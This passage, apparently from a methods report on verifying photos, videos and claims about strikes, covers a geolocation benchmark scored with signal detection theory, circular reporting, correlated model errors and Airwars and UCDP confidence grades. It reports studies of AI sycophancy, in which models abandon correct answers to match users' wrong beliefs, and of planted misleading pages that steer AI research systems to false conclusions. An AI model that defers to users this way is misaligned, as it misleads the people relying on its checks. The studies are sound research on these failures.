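GeoVerify, the other task in *GeoContext*, is closer to what a verifier does. The models received a photograph and the name of a place, and had to judge whether the photographer had stood within 150 m of it. Zhang and Wang were thinking of delivery and taxi companies that ask drivers to prove their arrival with a photograph. For false claims, they used places in five distance bands, from 150–300 m to 3–6 km away. Where possible, they chose places similar in kind to the true one, so that a model couldn't reject a famous museum just because the photograph showed no museum.

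GeoVerify is also easier to score than GeoHint because it only compares two known positions. In GeoHint, a program had to convert each named place into coordinates, and Zhang and Wang found four faults in that step that together had reversed their main result.

Accuracy alone would still be misleading because it depends on how many of the claims are true. Over all distances, Gemini accepted 93.5% of true claims and 35.1% of false ones, while Opus 5 accepted 47.2% of true claims and 13.1% of false ones. If half of the claims are true, Gemini is right 79% of the time and Opus 5 is right 67% of the time. If only one in six is true, Gemini is right 70% of the time and Opus 5 is right 80% of the time, but a model that rejected every claim would be right 83% of the time.

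Zhang and Wang therefore used signal detection theory, which separates a model's ability to distinguish true from false claims from its general willingness to say yes. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of true claims that the model accepts, and the false-acceptance rate F. The sensitivity, written d′, is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The theory treats the model as if it scored each claim and accepted those above some threshold. True claims tend to score higher than false ones, and d′ is the distance between their average scores. If d′ is 0, the model accepts true and false claims equally often. A model that accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones has a d′ of about 1, which Zhang and Wang take as the minimum for usable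 discrimination.

The threshold determines the response bias:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means the model is biased towards accepting claims, and a positive c means it is biased towards rejecting them. For the nearest false claims, c was −1.14 for Gemini and +0.23 for Opus.

No model reached a d′ of 1 for false claims 150 to 300 m away. Gemini had the highest, 0.68, and Opus had 0.32. The formula gives the false-acceptance rate F at that distance. For Gemini, z(93.5%) is 1.51, so z(F) is 1.51 − 0.68 = 0.83 and F is about 80%. For Opus, z(47.2%) is −0.07, so z(F) is −0.07 − 0.32 = −0.39 and F is about 35%. The table lists the implied rates and resulting likelihood ratios for the nearest and farthest false claims.

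| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 93.5% | 47.2% |
| **False claims 150–300 m away:** d′ | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Implied false-acceptance rate | 80% | 35% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Likelihood ratio of a "no" | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **False claims 3–6 km away:** d′ | 2.36 | 1.95 |
| Implied false-acceptance rate | 20% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | 5 | 22 |

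If the alternative to the claimed place is one street away, a "yes" would raise a 50% chance that the claim is true to only 54% with Gemini and 58% with Opus. Gemini's "no" is more informative because Gemini rarely rejects a true claim. If the alternative is several kilometres away, a "yes" from Opus is much stronger evidence than one from Gemini, even though Gemini has the higher d′, because Opus is stricter. The estimate for Opus is uncertain, since it answered only about a third as many questions as Gemini and accepted very few of the distant false claims.

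The models' stated confidence didn't reveal most of these errors. Across all five models, 83.8% of false acceptances came with a confidence of 0.8 or more. The smaller Qwen model gave at least 0.8 for all 177 of its false acceptances. Opus did so for only 9.8% of its false acceptances, so a confidence cut-off could filter out most of Opus's mistakes but few of the other models'.

Two controls tested whether the models were using the photographs at all. When Zhang and Wang replaced each photograph with one from another continent, the models accepted 5.0% of the claims, compared with 37.7% of false claims in the main test. With a plain grey image they accepted none. But Haiku accepted 18.1% of the claims when shown the wrong continent, just under the 20% limit above which Zhang and Wang had decided beforehand to treat the test as invalid, so its results are weak evidence about checking places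 from pictures.

They had also decided to call the result informative if d′ was below 0.5 for the nearest false claims and above 1.5 for the farthest. For all models combined, d′ was 0.33 for the nearest and 1.20 for the farthest, so the pooled result is inconclusive by that rule. Only Opus met both conditions. The results show how the models differ more clearly than they show how hard the task is in general.

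GeoVerify also doesn't show that the claim misled the models. It never had them locate the same photographs without a claim, and many street photographs may not contain enough detail to distinguish two places 200 m apart. The models didn't have the maps or street-level imagery that an investigator would compare with the picture. The sites were all in dense, walkable city centres, mostly popular with tourists, and the prompts were in English.

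### Do text verifiers agree with what they are told?

A text verifier might be biased towards the claim as worded, or towards what the user seems to believe. The evidence for the second bias is much stronger.

On X, users often ask Grok whether a post is true. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 of these requests from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called true or false, it called 51.4% true, so it wasn't simply confirming or rejecting every post.

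To check whether Grok's verdicts were right, Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to Perplexity's search model, which agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity were always right, Grok would have rated as true about 81% of the true posts and 16% of the false ones in that sample, a likelihood ratio of about 5. The real ratio could be lower, because two systems that search the same web can make the same mistakes.

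Some models lean towards answering "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts and varied the wording. For example, "Is this clause valid or void?" became "Is this clause valid?" In English, the yes/no wording produced 31% to 203% more negative answers. When Braun asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", four of the five models again said "no" more often, although "no" now meant that the clause was valid, so they were favouring the word rather than disagreeing. The pattern didn't hold consistently in German or Polish, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

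Telling a model what the user believes more consistently biases its answer toward that belief, an effect known as sycophancy. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 factual questions, asked without a suggestion and with a right or wrong one. Every model was most accurate with a right suggestion and least accurate with a wrong one. On average across topics, a wrong suggestion overturned about 20% of the answers that models had got right without one, and a right suggestion corrected about 53% of those they had got wrong. Larger models resisted wrong suggestions better.

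The wording mattered too. The most damaging version was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut average accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points, and attributing it to ChatGPT lowered it less. Whether users called themselves experts made almost no difference. Seo and colleagues caution that "we" may have led models to continue the user's text instead of answering the question. The models also had to reply in a word or phrase and couldn't look anything up.

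A suggested answer can bias a model even when it has retrieved evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models that answered health questions from documents. The models' answers were correct most often when the question presupposed the right answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it presupposed the wrong one. A wrong presupposition often outweighed helpful documents.

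A friendlier manner can increase the bias from a suggested answer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to sound warm had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals when users stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the users also expressed emotion.

The task itself can suggest the answer. *BrokenMath* (2025) gave models false mathematical statements to prove. When the researchers told one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite, it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. The model mostly tried to prove whatever the prompt asked it to prove. An instruction to "find evidence that the army bombed the market" is therefore a poor way to start a check.

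A one-sided search doesn't always change the verdict. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a verifier in which a language model writes an imaginary fact-checking article and the system then searches for passages that resemble the article. They told the model to write articles that supported a claim, opposed it or gave both sides. For the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple advertisement, the supporting article cited a biography of Steve Jobs, and the opposing one called the story a popular myth.

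Only 42% of the documents found with either a supporting or an opposing article were found in both cases, yet the verdicts hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring, but the system used a small model and a prepared collection of evidence, and a one-sided search of the open web might distort verdicts more. A reviewer would also have seen quite different saved evidence in each case.

### Keeping the suggestion out of the first check

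Telling a model to ignore a suggestion works poorly. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models on contested yes/no questions, with added hints that the answer was yes or no. An instruction not to be sycophantic partly helped some models and made others worse.

The models then reasoned through the opposite assumption before answering, following ten worked examples. This brought the effect of the hint close to zero in most models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against the hints, leaned further against them. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment shows that the answers became more stable but can't show whether they became more accurate.

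In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested hiding which side of a dispute the user was on. They wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning, with an account from each side. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model tended to favour whichever account the user called "my side". Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side. The researchers then gave each model the answer of a fresh copy that had seen the same accounts labelled only "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced the bias more than any of the instructions they tried.

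But the models didn't always follow the blind answer. GPT-4.1 followed it 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, so a verifier should save the blind answer where later steps can't change it. In a similar test on race and gender, Christian and Mazor showed the models a cleaned-up text after the original and told them to consider only the new one. The models' answers were still far from those of a copy that had never seen the original. So the first check has to run in a new session.

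Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a stated opinion enters a model's processing early and then biases how the model retrieves the answer.

A blind check is simple to set up for a photograph. The program removes the caption, the file name and the rest of the conversation, then gives one session only the image. That session lists possible places or dates, and may answer "unknown". A second session receives the claim, the saved list, and maps or street-level imagery, and looks for details that distinguish the candidates. If the caption is correct, the second session can still use it as a hint, which a verifier that never read it could not do. No experiment described here tested this whole procedure on photographs.

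A blind answer that matches the claim is evidence for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model places 25% of such photographs within 1 km of where they were taken. The blind answer then has a 25% chance of falling within 1 km of the claimed place if the caption is true, and perhaps a 1% chance if it is false. A match has a likelihood ratio of 25, while a miss has a ratio of 0.75 / 0.99, or about 0.76, and hardly counts against the caption. Someone who chooses a false caption carefully will name a place that looks similar, and a model may pick the same place by mistake. That would raise the 1% and make a match weaker evidence.

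A text verifier has to know what to check, but an operator can often turn the claim into an open question. For example, the operator can ask "Who is the CEO of PayPal?" instead of "Is Alex Chriss the CEO of PayPal?", which suggests a name. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of putting the same input to a model. According to Bhalla and Gligorić's summary, sycophancy was substantially higher when users made a statement than when they asked a question, and first-person wording increased it. An open question won't help if the first search result is out of date, as it was in the PayPal case.

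A model should not resist all suggestions, because users are sometimes right and can supply evidence that the model lacks. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing sycophancy can make a model worse at updating on such evidence. A verifier should change its answer if the user provides a dated satellite image, but not because the user says "I'm sure".

Operators can also choose how strict a verifier is. *Breaking Déjà Vu* (2026) describes a system that checks whether two images show the same place, so that a robot can correct its map. The system prompts its model to assume that the places differ unless strong evidence shows otherwise, because a false match can corrupt the map, while the robot can recover from a missed one. A human rights group might want similar strictness before publishing a location, but not when sorting thousands of videos for people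 to review. But strictness doesn't make a verifier better at telling true claims from false ones. When the claimed location was one street off, Opus rejected far more of the false claims than Gemini did, but it also rejected over half of the true ones.

An auditor can measure this bias by giving the verifier each photograph twice, once with the true location and once with a false one a known distance away. The auditor should report the acceptance rates for true and false claims separately. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* scores each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions where the correct answer is yes and questions where it is no, so a model that always answers yes gets zero.

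## When two sources count as two

After working out where and when a video was filmed, an investigator usually looks for a second source. Some groups, such as Airwars, grade reports partly by the number of sources behind them, but that number means little if one source copied another.

The Berkeley Protocol, by OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, distinguishes internal consistency from external corroboration. An item is internally consistent if it doesn't contradict itself. Investigators can also check a larger body of material for consistency if it all has the same source, provenance or author. External corroboration is support from information outside the item. Suppose one account posts three times that 40 people died in a strike. The posts are consistent, but they don't corroborate one another because they all come from the same source. Consistency is still worth checking,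 because if the third figure had been 60, at least one of the figures would be wrong.

### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, several reports look separate but rest on one origin. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, documented it in Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. Of 256 answers that had already passed the company's check for correctness, 85 cited several web addresses that led back to the same origin. Checking only for correctness would not have revealed this. The shared origin matters because if the original report is wrong, every page that copies it is wrong too.

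Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample covered only about 28% of the collection and the program recognised only similar wording. Of the 150 matched pairs they classified, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated pieces and 8 reproduced a press release. Another 27 were false matches between pages that shared standard text, such as a login notice.

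### What a second source adds

Suppose an investigator gives a claim odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A report with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. What a second source adds depends on where it got its information:

second source independent: 1/4 × 6 × 6 = 9, or 90%

second source a copy: 1/4 × 6 × 1 = 1.5, or 60%

A second report that copies the first has a likelihood ratio of 1 because, once the first existed, the copy would have appeared whether or not the claim was true.

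Many real cases fall between these two. The investigator then needs the likelihood ratio of the second report given the first:

P(second report | first report, claim true) / P(second report | first report, claim false)

In an invented example, a second outlet copies the first outlet's report half the time. Otherwise it does its own checking and reports 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The chance of a second report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is false. A second report is therefore about 1.5 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one (0.8 / 0.55).

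| Chance that the second outlet copies | Likelihood ratio of its report | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 90% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 83% |
| 25% | 2.2 | 76% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 100% | 1 | 60% |

Even a 10% chance that the second report is copied from the first nearly halves its likelihood ratio. An outlet that checks for itself rarely reports a false claim, so a second report of a false claim is more likely than not a copy.

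### Evidence of a different kind

A satellite image is usually a better check on a witness's post than a second post would be. Two people in the same town may have heard the same rumour or support the same side, so both posts could be wrong for the same reason. Clouds may hide a crater from the satellite, or the image may be too old to show it, but a rumour can't change what the image shows.

Suppose one post has already raised the odds that a strike happened to 6 to 4. If a second post is 80% likely when the strike happened and 40% likely when it didn't, it doubles the odds, and the probability rises to 75%. If the second source is instead a satellite image showing new damage, which is 60% likely when the strike happened and 10% likely when it didn't, it multiplies the odds by 6, and the probability rises to 90%.

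Evidence of a different kind can still fail to be independent. An analyst who has read the post may search the satellite image until they find some dark patch near the right spot. The image may also support only part of the claim. At Jebel Aulia, for example, marks on the ground supported the report of a strike but couldn't show that a drone carried it out.

### How investigators test for independence

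When two videos show the same explosion, investigators can work out where each was filmed. If the cameras were in different places, nearby objects will line up differently with the background. Cropping, mirroring or recompressing one video can't produce that effect. Two camera positions therefore indicate two recordings, unless someone generated or staged the scene. The people filming may still share a mistaken belief about who fired.

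Different uploaders are weaker evidence. One person can run several accounts, and a file can pass through private messages before several strangers post it.

Investigators also look for details that one source couldn't have taken from the other. If a second witness mentions a burnt-out bus that the first left out, and a later photograph shows the bus, the second witness probably didn't just repeat the first. Without a way to check it, the detail proves little, because the witness could have invented it. Shared mistakes suggest copying. If two reports misspell a village's name in the same unusual way, they probably have a common origin.

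The last test compares the sources' interests. The Houthis and the Saudi-led coalition both acknowledged the strike at al-Khamis. They were enemies, and neither had a reason to repeat the other's story. They disagreed about who was in the market, so their agreement corroborated only that the strike happened.

Metales and colleagues automated a version of the test for details. Their program extracts the names, numbers, dates and quotations from two reports of an event and calculates:

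novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later report

If eight of the ten items in the later report are also in the earlier one, the later report's novelty is 0.2. The program treats anything below 0.4 as a copy. It caught 91% of the articles that the language model phi4 had reworded, while a comparison of the wording caught none. When phi4 also added invented details, the program caught 74%.

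The program did much worse with articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. It flagged only 11 of 63 such pairs (17%), and 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 17 in favour of a shared source, though this figure depends on a single false alarm. A pass has a ratio of only about 1.2 (0.99 / 0.83) in favour of independence.

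### Search results that copy one another

Some AI verifiers count matching pages without checking where they came from. The one in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Information Verification* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) takes the top ten search results and labels their dates "Consensus" if they are less than a month apart. A method in *Fact-Checking at Scale* (Phan, Le-Duc and colleagues, 2025) first looks for a website stating that the image and caption don't match. If it finds none, it can accept the pair because one site contains the same image or a similar caption, even if that site copied a false caption.

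Metales and colleagues tested how repetition affects AI judges. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, attributed them to invented outlets, and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 whether each claim was true. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims.

| Lies accepted after the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
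| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 treated copies as confirmation and mostly ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected by identical copies, but it accepted every lie that came in three different wordings. It also overreacted to the note by rejecting all the claims, including true ones about invented people, even though three copies of one report should count as much as that report alone. The models had no other evidence about these people, so the experiment measures how they respond to repetition,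 not how well they find the truth.

Two other studies found similar effects. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that as the number of documents grew, paraphrased repeats swayed models more than distinct evidence did. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested an instruction to consider both credibility and repetition. The instruction reduced the effect of repetition, but among the Llama and OLMo models, only the largest Llama then ranked sources consistently by credibility.

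Removing copies before they reach the model is a more reliable remedy. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a collection of 15,084 real articles and showed the judges only one report from each group of copies. Without this filter, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% of those spread by copying, 14% of those in reworded articles, and 34% of those in reworded articles with invented details. The two judges in this test also accepted fewer true claims with the filter, by 2.4 and 10 percentage points.

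Counting the groups is not enough, because a copy that the program misses looks like a new source. In a simulation with ten copies of each lie, a rule that accepted any claim from two apparently separate groups accepted 57% of the lies and only half of the true claims. The program recognised 92% of copies, so its chance of missing at least one of the ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. A liar could therefore get past the rule more often by sending more copies.

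Training can also help. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for, among other things, citing pages with independent origins. They held the search results fixed for 512 questions, so the model wrote only the answers. The share of answers with independent support rose from 31% to 62%, according to a separate AI judge.

### Planted and machine-written pages

A single misleading source may be enough to deceive a verifier, even without others that appear to confirm it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) added misleading documents to the material that AI research systems used. Without these documents, no system reached the false conclusion. One document led to it in 54.7% of cases on average, three in 61.0% and five in 58.3%. A rule requiring a second independent origin would stop an attack that relied on a single page.

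Requiring two sources wouldn't stop a pair that agree on a lie and write it up separately. In the simulation by Metales and colleagues, every such lie passed the rule that required two groups, and the researchers call this kind of collusion unsolved. An investigator would have to look at the sources' interests or find evidence that neither source controls.

AI-generated text can create false agreement without anyone intending it. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) studied what happens when such text goes back into circulation. Complete false claims became more common, although they were endorsed less openly and often appeared in cautious or attributed wording. A later verifier might find the sentence "some reports suggest that the bridge collapsed" and count it as another report of the collapse. The verifier should first trace the sentence to a report that someone can examine.

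### When different models make the same mistake

Operators can also ask a second model to check the first. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so a shared mistake is better evidence of a common cause, as with the misspelt village. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer to 60% of these questions, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

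Later work found the same problem in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If their false-acceptance rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ:

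both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors on false claims raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, when the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts. If both models accept nearly all true claims, the likelihood ratio when both accept a claim is almost 200 if their errors are independent and almost 20 at the maximum. The ratio is also almost 20 for the better model's acceptance alone, so in the worst case the second model adds no evidence.

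Pairing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using two methods to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With the first method, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but they still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With the second, the different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

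### Asking one model many times

Asking one model the same question repeatedly takes less effort, but in the Protocol's terms it tests internal consistency. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to each question. On hard science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers were the same in 77% of the sets, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones would get more of these questions right. Agreement still weakly predicted correctness in every comparison, so answers that vary between attempts are a reason to check further.

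*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) considers how much of the wrong agreement among a model's samples comes from its stable preference for one answer to a particular question. If the preferred answer is wrong, drawing more samples will only measure that preference more precisely.

New evidence is more useful than another sample. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers to a medical question often agreed, and on three sets of questions 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On the hardest set, 79% were wrong. Telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieving evidence against the answers changed 14% to 27% of the wrong ones and 3% to 6% of the right ones, so most wrong answers still stayed the same.

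### Panels of models as judges

The case for panels is strongest when a question has many possible wrong answers. If the models make different mistakes, their wrong votes are spread over several answers, while their correct votes all go to one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models can identify correct reasoning better than models trained to judge it. Agreement should help a verifier that has to name a street or a date. It helps less with a true-or-false verdict, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

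A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel of n judges is worth, where ρ is now the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another, which is close to a verifier's job. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time (odds of about 10 to 1), whereas nine unanimous, independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time (about 10,000 to 1).

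*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of judges on picking the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Effective votes | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 3.8 | 63% | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
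| All six of the stronger models | 6 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| The six stronger models and five small ones | 11 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. They were still the most accurate panel. The panel of ten small models had far more effective votes but was the least accurate, partly because ties counted as wrong. Adding small models to the six stronger ones doubled the effective votes and raised accuracy slightly. On a second set of questions, where the stronger models had a smaller lead, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

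A panel with few effective votes can still be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations for labelling shopping data. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes but outperformed each of its members. Adding a new model family helped more than adding another prompt for a family already on the panel.

The average correlation between pairs of models can still understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answers. That share was more than twice what was predicted from the correlations between pairs.

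*Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows a stricter rule from Islamic scholarship, which assesses a saying by the chain of people who passed it on. In its system for AI agents, two claims can't corroborate each other if they come from the same model family or upstream source. Models from different families often make the same mistakes, so this rule is a minimum.

Operators can measure a panel's shared errors on claims whose truth they already know. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that works when the truth is unknown. They ask each model separately about two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, both models accept the false statement 10 times, and in 6 of these they also both accept the true one. The test finds those 6. If both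 models reject the true statement in the other 4, the test misses those errors, because two correct models would also accept one statement and reject the other.

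## How to state confidence

An investigator who has located and dated a video and found an independent second source still has to tell readers how sure they are of each claim. "Bombs hit the market" may be almost certain while "about 100 people died" is an estimate, and an account that states both with equal confidence hides the difference.

### What a report should disclose

The Berkeley Protocol, by OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, recommends that written reports identify gaps or uncertainties that could affect the findings. Investigators should also explain redactions, include facts that favour the accused, and say how complete their data are, especially if they left something out on purpose. They should separate what the material shows from their own judgement. At al-Khamis, for example, the footage showed only one clear crater, and investigators judged that there had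 been a second bomb.

The Protocol's reporting rules contain no numerical scale for confidence. Two investigators with the same evidence could both follow the rules, yet one might write "probably" and the other "it appears". Readers would learn why the investigators were unsure, but not how unsure they were.

Readers also need to know what it means if a report doesn't mention something. The UK government's *IRN Country Bulletin Security situation* (2026), which covers the war in Iran from 28 February to 18 March, warns that an event's absence from the bulletin doesn't show whether it happened. An AI verifier that finds no reports of an event should give the same warning and state the dates it searched.

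### Grades for the kind of evidence

Airwars gives each incident of civilian harm a grade. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023), written for the war in Gaza, defines five:

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A specific warring party has accepted responsibility for the harm |
| Fair | Two or more sources report the harm, with a reasonable level of detail, and it is attributed to a specific party |
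| Weak | Too little corroboration of the harm or of who caused it |
| Contested | Sources blame different parties, or the evidence is inconclusive |
| Discounted | Later information suggests that the original claim was wrong |

Airwars has a separate scale for who carried out the strike. A strike is "declared" if a party has acknowledged it, "likely" if at least two sources blame the same party, "contested" if sources disagree or name nobody, and a "single source claim" if only one source names a party.

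Two entries in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* show why the second scale is useful. In October 2023, five Palestinian paramedics were injured in Abasan al-Kabira, Gaza, and three were killed near the Al-Nada towers, also in Gaza. Airwars grades both incidents "fair", but the first is a single source claim that it could locate only to the town, while the second is a likely strike with an exact location.

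The meaning of "fair" also varies between conflicts. Local sources in Gaza rarely name Israel because they assume readers know who is bombing, so Airwars accepts an incident there as "fair" if one source names a party. Airwars' *Tracking and researching attacks at sea in the US, Israel, Iran war* (2026) allows an incident to be "fair" even if no source says who hit the ship. Airwars then marks the strike "contested" and lists Iran, Israel and the United States as possible attackers. These adjustments are sensible, but someone who compares the number of "fair" incidents in two wars may be comparing different standards.

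Airwars reports deaths as a range from the lowest to the highest figure, using each source's latest count. The range for one strike in Gaza City is 24–31, but nobody has calculated the chance that the true number falls inside it. Another strike has a range of 33–34, which could be narrow because the deaths are well documented or because the sources copied one another. The range also depends on how Airwars counts the missing. In Gaza, Airwars includes them only if a source says they were killed, whereas at sea it assumes they are dead after 96 hours without news of a rescue.

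Airwars also separates incidents by how far it has checked them. According to its *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026), "researched" incidents have linked sources but no reviewed death toll and no attribution. "Assessed" incidents have gone through at least three rounds of review.

### What "confirmed" means

Airwars uses "confirmed" to mean that harm has been admitted, not that it has the highest probability. In the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, Airwars estimated that the US-led coalition had killed 8,194 to 13,249 civilians. The United States admitted to just over 1,400 casualties, roughly a tenth to a sixth of Airwars' estimate, and the United Kingdom admitted to one. The UK's armed forces minister said in 2019 that this was the only casualty the government had evidence of, and that the government wasn't claiming there had been no others.

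The lack of an admission is therefore only weak evidence that an incident didn't happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military admits 15% of the incidents it caused and none that it didn't cause. The likelihood ratio of no admission is 0.85 / 1 = 0.85, so an investigator who was 80% sure that the incident happened should lower that to 77%. If the military admits almost nothing, the investigator's confidence should hardly change.

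An admission can also leave out most of what happened. In its *Monthly Civilian Casualty Report*, CJTF-OIR, the coalition's task force, accepted that its strike on Hawijah, Iraq, on 2 June 2015 had killed civilians, but said it couldn't confirm how many.

### How precise a location is

In Airwars' *Casualty Recording*, the most precise level for a location is "exact", which requires visual proof. Airwars locates other entries only to a nearby landmark, neighbourhood, district or town.

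The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which records deadly events in conflicts worldwide, uses seven levels. Högbladh (2026), in *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook*, defines them as follows:

1. exact location;
2. within about 25 km of a known point;
3. known only to a second-order administrative division, such as a district;
4. known only to a first-order division, such as a province;
5. somewhere along a river, border or long road, or in a region without clear limits;
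6. known only to the country;
7. in international waters or airspace.

In UCDP's data, "exact" (level 1) means only that the village or town is known, so the event could still be several streets from the point on the map.

UCDP also gives every event coordinates, with up to six decimal places. The sixth decimal place of a latitude corresponds to about 11 cm. If only the province is known, the coordinates are typically those of its centre, so anyone who maps the events without the precision code may see a cluster of killings where nothing happened.

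Death tolls can be misread in a similar way. UCDP gives low, best and high estimates, and an event can have a best estimate of 0 and a high estimate of 12. According to Högbladh, the 0 in such a case means that the reports support at least one death, but some doubt remains about the source or about who was responsible.

An admission can be useless to families if it is imprecise. The coalition admitted that a strike in Mosul on 14 March 2017 had killed 27 civilians, but Airwars had recorded five claims of civilian harm in the city that day. Relatives couldn't tell which strike the coalition meant until officials supplied coordinates accurate to one metre. Al Jazeera's *US military releases data on civilian harm in war on ISIL* reports that locations for 341 of the coalition's 344 "credible" incidents later became public, most accurate to within 100 metres.

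### Standards of proof

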